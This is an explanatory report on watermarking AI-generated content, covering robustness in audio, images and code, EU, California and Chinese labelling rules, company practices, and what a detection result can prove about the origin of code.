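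Other recent results are similar. *CochlearMark* (2026) reports that detection of its own mark fell from 87% to 20% when EnCodec's rate dropped from 24 to 6 kilobits per second. In the test by Wu and colleagues, their own system still scored 0.89 for detection at 3 kilobits per second. But WavTokenizer, a codec that compresses speech even more, lowered every system's score to between 0.49 and 0.62, close to chance.

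Marking speech while the model generates it can make the watermark more likely to survive. *NeuMark-Native* (2026) puts the message in the codes that a speech generator produces, before the codec turns them into sound, and reports its largest gains under neural codecs.

Some of these generators write audio tokens one after another, as a language model writes words, so the green-list scheme can work on them too. But the listener receives sound, so a detector must convert it back into tokens, and many of these differ from the originals and have new colours. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) measured the effect on Moshi, a speech model. After eight passes through a codec, a green-list detector found 8.3% of marked recordings at a false positive rate of at most 1%. The detector for the paper's own scheme, which is designed to survive changes to individual tokens, found 80.7%.

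Phone and internet calls also compress and filter speech. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), a system for marking calls on smartphones, detected 93% of marked speech at a 1% false positive rate under good conditions. It still worked with high-quality call codecs, but strong compression weakened it substantially.

### Flat graphics and pictures of text

A faint pattern is easy to hide in leaves, hair or gravel, where the pixel values already vary. On a logo with two flat colours, the same pattern may show up as speckle. Gowal and colleagues list logos, pixel art, sparse drawings, slow colour gradients and black-and-white images among the difficult cases. The encoder has to make the mark fainter on such images, so edits can destroy it more easily.

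The calculations by Petrov and colleagues treat a plain grey image as the best case, because every value in a middle grey can move up or down. They measure distortion with PSNR, which counts a change of two steps the same in a grey area as in a bush, but the human eye notices the change more easily in the grey area. A grey square can therefore hold hundreds of thousands of bits within a PSNR limit, though a viewer might notice a far smaller message.

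Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave nearly uniform images unmarked, and compare this to text without entropy, which a text watermark skips automatically. The two cases are not quite the same, because a provider can still mark a logo if it accepts a weaker or more visible pattern, but a forced token has no acceptable substitute.

Pictures of text are difficult to watermark for a similar reason. They are mostly plain background and sharp black shapes. Some methods hide bits in small changes to the shapes of the letters. *CoreMark* (2025) tested earlier methods of this kind on screenshots, which often reduce the resolution. The better one extracted its message with 81% to 94% accuracy for English and 79% to 95% for Chinese, but it was unstable with small fonts.

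Taking a screenshot of a program does not add an image watermark, because the user's computer makes the screenshot, not an image generator. If an image generator did draw a page of code, anyone could retype the code or extract it with text-recognition software, and the resulting text would not contain the image's watermark.

### Prose, code, images and audio compared

The amounts in this table are rough because the tests used different models and false positive rates. They apply to content from which nobody has deliberately tried to remove the watermark.

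| Content | Source of room | Typical payload | Content needed | Common edits that weaken the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Choices between acceptable words | Often only yes/no | A few hundred tokens, or more if the text is predictable | Replacing words, paraphrasing |
| Code | Names, comments and equivalent constructs | Often only yes/no; 20 to 24 bits in some schemes | Probably thousands of tokens for SynthID-Text; about 40 lines for marks in names and constructs | Renaming, removing comments, refactoring |
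| Image | Small changes to pixel values, or the choice of starting noise | 100 to 256 bits; 1,024 in Chunky Seal | One image of 256 × 256 or 512 × 512 pixels | Severe combinations of edits; for weaker systems, rotation and other spatial changes |
| Audio | Small changes to the sound wave or to a codec's representation of it | 10 to 48 bits, most often 16 | About one to three seconds | Neural codecs at low bitrates, changes of pitch or speed, added noise |

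## What does the law require for each type of output, and what do AI companies mark?

European Union law requires AI companies to mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, but the European Commission says this duty does not cover source code. Anthropic watermarks code anyway, because its supported models mark all the text they write.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers, meaning companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to mark the system's output in a form that software can read and to make the output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Breaking it could cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

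A mark without a detector does not satisfy the law, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make clear. The marks and detectors together must meet four requirements:

- Effective: people can use them to tell the system's output from other content.
- Reliable: they are accurate in normal conditions, across the variety of content that the system produces.
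- Robust: they remain accurate after common edits and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: they work alongside the marks and detectors of other companies.

Predictable text makes the second requirement hard to meet, because a watermark that works on essays may fail on a list of sports results. But Article 50(2) requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

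The European Commission says a provider does not have to use a method that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. Feasibility does not depend on a particular company's resources, so a small provider cannot use a shortage of engineers as an excuse. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. SWEET, EWD and most other schemes for predictable text still seem experimental, so a provider could reasonably argue that it need not use them yet. If one of them became accepted practice, providers would have to adapt.

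The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Both dates have passed, so the rule now applies to older systems too.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act does not prescribe any particular kind of mark. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out methods that companies can promise to use. The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have judged the Code adequate, so companies that sign it can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. A company that chooses other methods has to show the authorities that they are good enough, and different authorities will assess those methods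 individually.

For most content, the Code requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which can survive when someone strips the metadata. Free-form text, such as a chatbot reply, cannot carry metadata, so the Code requires only the watermark.

The Code makes an exception for "very short text" and adds that free-form text longer than 200 tokens still needs a watermark. Freshfields takes this to mean that companies may leave anything under 200 tokens unmarked. The requirements then look like this:

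| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes, if the file format supports it | Yes |
| Text in a file that can hold metadata | Yes | Yes, unless very short |
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | Not possible | Yes |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not possible | No |
| Source code | Outside Article 50(2) | Outside Article 50(2) |

One layer of marking is also enough for an AI system built into a physical product if the system mainly gives instructions and keeps its output from leaving the product. The European Commission gives a car's navigation system as an example.

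A company may also log its outputs, but a log alone does not satisfy the Code.

#### The 200-token threshold

Detection can still be unreliable at the threshold of 200 tokens, which is roughly 150 words of English. In the SynthID-Text test by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector missed most watermarked prose passages of this length. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that a watermark may be less reliable in free-form text of this kind than in a very long text, but they still require one.

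The threshold also does not depend on entropy. A 250-token series of ice hockey updates needs a watermark even though it may carry almost no signal, while a 150-token poem that might carry a clear signal does not need one. A provider that runs its usual watermarking software on the hockey updates has arguably done what the Code asks, even if the model had too few choices for a detector to find anything. But Article 50(2) also requires the output to be detectable, so the provider would still have to rely on the limits of technical feasibility.

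The Commission Guidelines and the Code seem to treat some short answers differently. The Guidelines exclude short sequences such as single words, image captions and button labels. A chatbot's 100-token answer to a history question is longer than any of these, so it seems to fall under Article 50(2). But the Code doesn't require a mark, because the answer cannot hold metadata and is too short for the watermarking rule. A company that has signed the Code can presumably rely on that, while one that hasn't would need to argue that no suitable mark is feasible.

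#### Who can use the detectors

Signatories must provide a detector free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Members of the public must be able to use the detector if they may come across the content.

Free-form text is again an exception. Bontcheva and colleagues allow companies to restrict the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because a weak watermark can produce misleading results. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The restriction must end when more reliable detectors become standard.

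Companies also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Without this, a person with a text of unknown origin would have to try each company's detector in turn. Freshfields lists several ways to make detectors interoperable, including a shared detection service and a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

### Why source code is exempt

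The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in December 2025, treated the marking of software as an unsolved technical problem. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues described code as a specific type of AI-generated text and asked for advice on "feasible approaches to marking AI-generated software code". They also asked about "other challenging kinds of content", such as very short texts, where a mark would greatly reduce quality or usefulness.

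The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026) no longer listed the question about code, but it made an exception for very short text that a watermark could not mark reliably. Both drafts left the scope of the law to the Commission, which was writing its Guidelines at the same time.

The Commission exempted code from the rule entirely. The exemption was already in a draft of the Guidelines that was open for comment until 3 June, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, called it "a sensible carve-out". The law firm William Fry explained that the Guidelines treat source code as a technical output. The final text kept the exemption. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, the day the Guidelines appeared.

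The Guidelines define source code as "content written in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language" that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. Such content counts as source code even though it consists of text characters. The exemption also covers database queries in SQL, configuration files in YAML or JSON, scripts and software libraries.

Article 50(2) aims to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation by helping people distinguish AI-generated content from other content. The European Commission concludes that the rule does not target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people are not meant to interpret, verify or act on. It bases this conclusion on the rule's purpose rather than on the weakness of watermarks. A Python script gives instructions to a computer, so on this reasoning the public has little need for a mark in it.

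The reason for exempting code affects how long the exemption is likely to last. If the exemption depended on watermarks being weak, it would lose its justification once someone developed a strong one. An exemption based on the purpose of code could remain even if every program could carry a perfect mark. The concessions for free-form text, by contrast, depend on current technology, which the Code expects to improve.

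The Commission's reasoning is open to objection. Programmers read code, check it and act on what they find. Code also seems to fit the Guidelines' definition of text, a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and interpret. And people can deceive each other about who wrote a program. A student may hand in a model's work as their own, a job applicant may do the same in a coding test, and a contractor may charge for hours of programming that a model did in a minute. These are among the cases in which people most want to know where code came from, although they don't mislead the public as a fake news photograph does.

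### Comments, README files, web pages and SVG images

The exemption is simple to apply to a Python script but harder to apply to files that mix code with writing or pictures for people. The Guidelines mention comments but not README files, HTML pages or SVG images, so whether those are exempt has to be worked out from the definition and its purpose. The Guidelines are also non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively.

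#### Comments

Source code "may also include natural-language comments" if they form an integral part of it. A one-line comment that explains a loop should qualify. A long user manual at the top of a source file is less certain to qualify, because it addresses people who may never look at the code. Some documentation tools copy comments from source files into web pages for users, and the company that runs the AI model cannot know in advance whether that will happen.

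The exemption therefore extends to comments, the part of a program that is easiest to watermark. In tests by Lin and colleagues, detectors missed most watermarked programs once the comments and explanations were removed. An exemption based on technical difficulty would exclude comments before any other part of a program.

#### README files

A README file introduces a software project to potential users. It usually contains ordinary prose in Markdown, a markup language that uses symbols for headings and bold type. Someone could argue that the whole file is source code, because the definition includes markup languages and a computer interprets the symbols.

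That argument would exempt a large share of the text that Article 50(2) is supposed to cover, because chatbots often format their ordinary answers in Markdown. A README is also meant for people to read and act on. The better reading is that its prose needs a mark if it is long enough, but its code samples do not.

The Guidelines exempt comments, but they exempt contextual information only where it is an integral part of the source code. A README is normally a separate file, which weakens any argument from a provider that it is exempt as contextual information.

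#### HTML pages

Browsers interpret HTML, the markup language of web pages, so it meets the definition more clearly than Markdown does. The tags that create a menu or a table are code. But if a model writes a 900-word news article and puts it between HTML tags, readers see only the article. If the tags made the whole article exempt, a provider could avoid the rule just by changing the output format.

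The Guidelines take a similar approach to three-dimensional images. A provider must mark the finished image, but not the mesh of points from which software builds it. By analogy, a provider would have to mark the visible article but not the HTML tags. The comparison isn't perfect, because the user's own browser turns HTML into a page, and the Guidelines also exclude the results of simple data processing, such as a rendered frame.

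A JSON file that configures a server is exempt. But if a JSON file contains long product descriptions that an online shop will show to customers, those descriptions are prose for people, whatever the file format.

A watermark can survive the move from HTML to plain text, with some loss. Copying an article from a browser removes the tags, so the detector uses different preceding tokens when it checks the text just after each missing tag. If the hash uses four preceding tokens, as in the SynthID-Text experiments, each missing tag can spoil the evidence from up to four tokens after it. This would hardly matter in long paragraphs, but it could matter more in a page full of links and short table cells.

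#### SVG images

An SVG file describes a picture in markup, for example by giving the centre, radius and colour of a circle. The file appears as code in a text editor and as a picture in a browser. The Guidelines define an image as a static representation of visual information that people can see, and a displayed SVG fits that definition.

Purpose again seems the best guide. The Guidelines exempt "icon-scale graphics", so a small arrow on a button needs no mark. A large chart with invented election results could mislead people as easily in SVG as in any other format, so it would be strange if the law covered the chart only when it was saved as a PNG.

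In practice, Anthropic treats SVG as an image format, attaching the same kind of signed record to Claude's SVG files as to its PNG and JPEG files. The Code's second layer is harder to apply, because an SVG file contains no pixels for an image watermark to alter. A language model writes SVG as tokens, so a text watermark could use the model's choices between tokens, such as whether a coordinate is 120 or 121. Converting the file to a PNG would remove that mark.

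#### What a coding assistant writes

One session with a coding assistant can produce several of these types. The assistant might explain a bug in chat, correct three lines of a source file, add a comment, update the README and send a request to a website. Under the Guidelines, the explanation and the README are text, the correction and the comment are source code, and the web request is an action that no person is supposed to perceive directly. The model's hidden reasoning is outside the rule too.

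The Guidelines also exempt some technical material that isn't code. A provider need not mark engineering designs, technical instructions or internal documentation if only a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned will see them and the provider has safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A public README would not qualify, because anyone can read it.

### What companies say they mark

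By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Only 82 of them had signed the section on marking, GeekWire reported. Those 82 included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The other section, on visible labels, is for organisations that use AI to make deepfakes or write published text.

Signing the Code does not commit a company to marking source code, because the Code covers only what Article 50(2) covers. Whether the programs a company's AI generates carry a watermark therefore depends on how the company has built its system.

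#### Anthropic

Anthropic marks more than the law requires. Its watermark applies to all text from supported models, including text from its programming tool Claude Code and text generated through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The mark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region.

Law and practice also differ on translations. The European Commission lists AI translations of text among the minor alterations that need no mark, along with grammar correction. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. When Claude only corrects grammar, it may change too few words for a detector to find the watermark.

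In each case, the watermark depends on the model's choices, not on the legal category of the text. A company that wanted to leave source code unmarked would need software to detect where code starts and stops in each response, and would have to decide whether to mark comments. Running the watermark everywhere is simpler, even though code will carry little of it. Anthropic describes roughly this approach when it says that code "has generally less watermarking than some other forms of text". It adds that the effect on the code itself is negligible.

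So the statement that marking covers Claude Code means that the watermarking software is running, but a detector may still not find the mark in a particular function. A long explanation from Claude Code in the chat window may be easier to recognise than the twenty lines of Python that came with it.

Sampling settings can weaken the mark further. Anthropic warns about changing temperature, top-p or top-k on Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. It gives no such warning for its newer models, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The difference could matter particularly for code, because developers may lower the temperature to get more consistent programs.

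Few programmers can check for the mark themselves, because Anthropic offers its text detector only as a private preview. The eligible groups closely match the Code's list of experts, and Anthropic has also admitted some businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the law. A volunteer who maintains a software project and receives a suspicious contribution would not obviously qualify. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for files, but it looks for signed metadata, which code copied from a chat window doesn't include.

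Anthropic's account of code and prose has also drawn criticism from 404 Media, which objected that the company describes code as needing exact output but treats different words in prose as "equally good". Writers may well disagree that two words are interchangeable, but the watermark uses the same rule for code and prose. At every token, it replaces one source of randomness with another. Without it, the model would still have chosen between the same two words at random, so the objection applies to how language models write, even when there is no watermark.

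#### Google, OpenAI and others

Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot and a separate system for images and video. In its developer guide, Google warns that the text watermark is less effective on factual responses, because they can't be varied as much without becoming less accurate. The watermark is also less effective on code for the same reason.

OpenAI announced text watermarking for the EU in October 2026, as Hamamoto reports. It had feared that watermarking would drive customers away, but it has less reason to worry now that its main competitors have promised to mark their text too.

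The companies also differ in what they generate. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that Anthropic has announced no marks for audio or video, because Claude does not produce either natively. Anthropic therefore depends heavily on text watermarks, which are weaker than those for images or sound. Google can place much stronger marks on its images and videos, but it has the same difficulty as Anthropic when Gemini writes code.

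### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It does not cover text, including source code, so the weakness of text watermarks does not affect compliance. The provider must include a hidden disclosure with its own name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. California passed the Act in 2024, and an amendment in 2025 moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50(2).

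China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services whose output could confuse or mislead the public must add a label that people can see or hear. For text, this can be a notice at the beginning, middle or end. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks within the content but do not require them.

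| Output | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the Code | Hidden disclosure, with a visible label if the user wants one | Visible or audible label where the public could be misled; hidden label in metadata |
| Prose | Watermark above 200 tokens; signed metadata as well in files that can hold it | No requirement | Visible label where the public could be misled; hidden label in the metadata of files |
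| Source code | Exempt | No requirement | No separate rule |

The Chinese measures neither name source code as a type of content nor exempt it, so the legal status of code is less clear than in the EU. If the measures do apply to a program, the provider could comply without a statistical watermark. A visible notice can go in a comment on the first line, however predictable the code is, and does not affect how the program runs. But anyone who wants to hide where the code came from can delete that line.

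## What can a watermark result prove about the origin of code?

If a detector rarely raises false alarms, a mark it finds in code is good evidence that a particular company's model processed that code. The mark cannot show who used the model or who owns the program. Failing to find a mark proves very little, because detectors miss many marked programs.

### From a detector result to a probability

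The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change our view of a text's origin. It is the probability of getting that result if the company's model wrote the text, divided by the probability of getting it if a person wrote the text without the model. Multiplying the odds that the model wrote the text, as estimated before the test, by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company that watermarks text has published its detector's error rates, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% for both prose and code, and the detector finds 95% of marked prose but only 30% of marked code. Suppose also that, before the test, the model and a human are equally likely to have written the text.

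| | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if the detector finds a mark | 0.95 / 0.001 = 950 | 0.30 / 0.001 = 300 |
| Likelihood ratio if it finds none | 0.05 / 0.999 = 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.999 = 0.70 |
| Chance that the text is AI-made, after a mark | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Chance that the text is AI-made, after no mark | 4.8% | 41% |

A detected watermark is almost as strong evidence of AI origin in code as in prose. The low detection rate on code mainly makes negative results less informative. If the chance of AI origin is 50% before the test, finding no watermark lowers it to about 5% for prose but only to 41% for code.

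Even the 5% for prose is right only if the sole possible AI author is the model whose key the detector has. If half of all AI-made texts came from other companies' models, prose with no detected mark would have a 34% chance of being AI-made, and code would have a 46% chance.

Published results on code give weaker evidence than the invented rates. EWD, the entropy-weighted detector, found 46.6% of marked HumanEval programs at a 1% false positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 47. SWEET found 83.5%, but with a false positive rate of up to 5%, so its ratio could be as low as 17. Outsiders cannot calculate either ratio for deployed systems. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider has good reason to switch the watermark off where entropy is low, and that no provider discloses whether it does so or for how much of its output.

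Some detectors report a percentage instead of a yes or no. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, warns that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled score or an estimated share of AI-like sentences. The figure can be a probability of AI origin only if it includes an assumption about how likely AI origin was before the test. The same applies to Anthropic's statement that someone with the key can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". The key can help produce a likelihood ratio, but the prior odds have to come from elsewhere.

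### Scanning thousands of files

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a scan of 10,000 human-written files produces about ten false alarms. If nobody had used the model, every flag would be wrong.

Now suppose the model wrote 1% of the 10,000 files. The detector flags about 30 of the 100 AI-made files, missing the other 70, and about 10 of the 9,900 human ones, so a quarter of its flags are false. With the EWD rates, only 32% of the flagged files would be AI-made, and with SWEET's the share could be as low as 14%. A company that scans its whole codebase should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look further. A flag is stronger evidence when someone already had a specific reason to suspect the file.

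Running several companies' detectors on the same file raises the chance of a false alarm. Six independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, have a combined rate of about 0.6%, or about 60 false alarms in 10,000 files. *ByteMark* (2026) found that when a detector had to try six candidate tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, its uncorrected false positive rate was close to that of six independent tests.

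#### Repeated boilerplate

The calculation of ten false alarms also assumes that the stated error rate is right. That rate can be wrong for code, because programs contain so much boilerplate, such as import lines, test templates and licence notices.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* gives an extreme example from ordinary formatted text, an unmarked 256-token passage that repeated the same line-break and bullet sequence many times. The green-list test counted every repetition as new evidence, so it put the chance of an unmarked text scoring that high at 1 in 10²¹.

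In a milder case, one short sequence appears 20 times in a 200-token file, and half the vocabulary is green. A threshold of z > 3.09 should give a false positive rate of 0.1%. But for half of the keys, the 20 repeated tokens are all green, and the file then needs only a modest surplus of green tokens among the other 180 to exceed the threshold. The real rate is about 1.9%, or about 190 expected false alarms in 10,000 such files.

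Counting each repeated sequence only once largely corrects this error. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the threshold needed in practice was then close to the theoretical 3.09. The correction need not reduce detection power much, according to *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), whose tests had 15% to 20% repeated data. However, those texts carried a strong signal, and the same loss could matter more in a short program, which carries little.

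Boilerplate shared between files causes a different problem, which this correction does not solve. If all 10,000 files consisted of the same licence notice, the detector would flag either all of them or none with a given key. One key in a thousand would flag them all, so the average over keys would still be ten false alarms, but a company with such a key would get 10,000. Real files overlap less, so their false alarms would come in smaller clusters. A provider can reduce the risk by removing known boilerplate before scoring and by testing its actual key on a large collection of code written before it introduced the watermark.

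Repetition can also inflate detection rates. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* notes that programs that fail their tests often end in repeated code or text, which makes their watermarks look stronger. A detection rate measured on all of a model's output may therefore overstate the rate for working programs.

### Four claims about origin

People may use a positive result to support any of four claims:

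1. A model processed the code.
2. A model wrote the code.
3. A particular person used the model.
4. A particular person or company owns the code.

A watermark directly supports only the first. Anthropic says its watermark can establish only that Claude "was likely involved with the content at some point".

Even this first claim has exceptions. Someone may have forged the mark, or another model may have picked up traces of it by training on the watermarked model's output. People may also have changed the code after the model processed it. Feng and colleagues describe an attack called piggyback spoofing, in which someone alters critical content in a marked text without removing the mark. An attacker could add a back door to a marked source file, and the detector would still link the file to the model. A mark in a file is therefore poor evidence that the model wrote any particular line.

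The second claim is harder to support because, as Anthropic says, the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A detected mark therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those two explanations. Suppose a programmer writes a function in Python and asks Claude to translate it into Java. Claude chooses the Java tokens, so the result may carry a mark even though the programmer designed the algorithm. In another file, the programmer may have written all the code and Claude only the comments, which are the easiest part to mark.

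The Academy of Experts' *AI Watermarking and Expert Evidence* makes the same distinction for expert witnesses. An expert might use AI to check spelling, improve a report's structure, draft passages from their own analysis, or analyse the evidence and suggest an opinion. The article argues that a watermark cannot distinguish between these uses, and that a paragraph might carry one after only three grammatical corrections. The last example seems unlikely, because Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own choices for a watermark to register. A clear watermark is therefore some evidence that the AI did more than proofread, but it doesn't show whether the expert or the AI did the analysis.

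A watermark supports the third claim only if it contains information about the user. Anthropic says its watermark and key contain none, but Nemecek and colleagues explain why nobody outside the company can confirm this. A provider could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matched, without hiding any message in the text. Nemecek and colleagues do not say that Anthropic does this, but they say it would take an audit of its keys to find out.

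Tracing individual users in this way would also increase the risk of error. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys. If a provider tested a human-written file against 1,000 customers' keys, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one match would be 63%. To keep the overall rate at 0.1%, each key would need a rate of about one in a million, and short programs rarely contain enough signal for that.

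Even a correct match would identify an account, not the person using it. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, compares a watermark to a car's registration, which identifies the registered keeper but does not show who was driving during an accident.

The fourth claim concerns ownership, which depends on copyright law, employment and contracts. Anthropic states that its mark does not indicate ownership or authorship. A company may own a program whether or not the program carries a mark.

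### Copyright registration

In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), this appears settled now that the Supreme Court has declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a work attributed entirely to a machine. How much a person must contribute when using AI is less clear. The law firm Sterne Kessler describes the test as whether a human had enough creative control over the work's expression.

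*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns this second question. In 2022, the artist Jason Allen applied to register an image without disclosing that he had made it with the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office already knew about the image because it had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The Office asked Allen to exclude the AI-generated parts and refused registration when he would not. The case was still pending in a Colorado federal court on 28 May 2026.

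A watermark would have contributed little to this dispute, because Allen and the Office agree that he used Midjourney and disagree about whether his prompts amount to authorship. According to Mondaq, the Office regards prompts as ideas or instructions and says that Allen could have registered only the edits he made afterwards.

For a program, a detector could at most show that an applicant had concealed the use of AI. If the applicant claims only the human-written parts, the Office needs to know which parts those are, and a single score for the whole file cannot identify them. A missing watermark would not prove human authorship either.

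Records made during the work are more useful. Sterne Kessler advises lawyers to have clients document their creative contributions. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting their engineers' contributions to AI-generated software and relying more on trade secrets, which do not require a human author.

### Open-source licence claims

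Open-source licences let people reuse code under conditions, such as keeping the author's name or releasing modified versions under the same terms. A dispute over AI-generated code may therefore depend on whether the model copied someone's work.

Anonymous contributors to the code-hosting site GitHub sued in the US over the use of their code to train OpenAI and Microsoft models. They said the models produced code similar to theirs without the copyright information. They sued under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing such information. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) explains that this information can include a work's licence. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the section 1202 claim in September 2026, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin writes for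 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief arguing for that result. The trial court had allowed separate claims for breach of the open-source licences to continue, according to the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

The contributors would have to compare the model's output with their own code to show copying. A watermark could show that the output came from a certain model, but not which training example it resembled. The watermark would also be weakest where the copying was most exact, because a model has almost no choice of tokens when it reproduces memorised code.

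A different problem arose with chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. In March 2026, its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a complete rewrite and replaced the LGPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms, with the more permissive MIT licence. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the argument that followed over whether rewriting code with a language model is a legitimate way to escape such conditions.

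Blanchard openly said he had used Claude, so a watermark would only have confirmed a known fact. People disagreed about whether the new code was independent of the old. In the account Willison quotes, Blanchard says he started in an empty repository without access to the old source and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or the related GPL. The repository also contains a detailed plan for the rewrite. These records are much better evidence about the process than a watermark, though they cannot show whether Claude had learned the old library's code in training.

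### Contracts about AI use

How much a watermark proves in a contract dispute depends on what the contract forbids. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that, for rules in general, a watermark is uninformative if they allow disclosed AI drafting but highly informative if they prohibit text written by a model.

If a contractor promised not to use AI tools at all, a watermark in the code is direct evidence of a breach, because any processing by a model would break the promise. If the contractor promised only that people would write the code, they could reply that Claude had translated it or added the comments. If the contract allows AI but requires disclosure, the client also has to show that the contractor did not disclose its use. The contractor cannot count the watermark itself as disclosure. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg similarly says that under EU law, a provider's invisible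 mark does not replace a company's own duty to inform people.

A large delivery gives better evidence than a single file. Suppose a contractor delivers 20 files and the invented rates for code apply. If the model wrote them all, the detector has a 99% chance of flagging at least two. If people wrote them all, that chance is about 0.02%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5,000, compared with 300 when a single file is tested and flagged. This calculation assumes the results are independent, so the investigator must first remove any boilerplate the files share.

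The client may not be able to run the test, though, because a company that suspects a contractor might not qualify for the private preview of Anthropic's text detector. A contract that requires the contractor to keep development records and show them on request would be easier to enforce.

### Student work

Programming exercises are among the hardest texts to watermark because they are often short and have standard answers. With the invented rates, if 60 of 300 students submitted programs written by the model, the detector would find only 18 of them. It would also have about a one in five chance of falsely flagging at least one of the 240 honest students. This risk grows with repeated testing. Over ten exercises, the detector would falsely flag about 30 of 3,000 honest students at least once.

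Past errors by AI detectors that look for machine-like style give reason for caution. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven such detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Nemecek and colleagues note that this bias doesn't transfer directly to watermark detectors, which look for the effect of a key rather than predictable phrasing. A watermark may still be easier to detect in some languages than in others.

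A correct detection may not show that a student broke the rules. A student could have written a program and asked Claude to rename the variables, which one course might allow and another forbid. According to Schnell, concluding from a suspicious text that a particular student used AI requires more evidence, and concluding that this use was a violation requires more still. He suggests asking the student to explain the work or adapt it to a new example. For a program, a teacher could change one requirement and watch the student modify the code. This tests whether the student understands the code, though doing poorly under pressure does not prove that a model wrote the original.

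How a university handles a detection result also matters. A New York court annulled a misconduct finding that involved a 100% score from Turnitin, a style-based detector, and ordered the university to clear the student's record. According to *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), the university had failed to consider contrary evidence or give the student a meaningful chance to respond. A university that relied on a watermark in the same way could face the same objection.

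### Watermarks as evidence in court

As of early December 2026, no court or agency is known to have weighed a hidden text watermark as evidence in a ruling. The nearest case was a trademark dispute in which an English judge considered visible Getty Images watermarks that appeared in AI-generated pictures. According to Barry Sookman (2025), the judge found that some examples were real but could "arrive at no determination as to the statistical probability" of such marks appearing. A court assessing a text watermark will need this kind of statistical evidence.

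US federal courts assess scientific evidence under the *Daubert* standard, which asks five things about a method:

- whether people can test it;
- whether it has gone through peer review;
- what its known or potential error rate is;
- whether standards govern its use;
- whether the relevant experts generally accept it.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) applied these factors to the green-list scheme, Unigram and a public version of SynthID-Text. All three met the factors for testing and peer review, partly met the one for acceptance, and failed those for error rates and standards.

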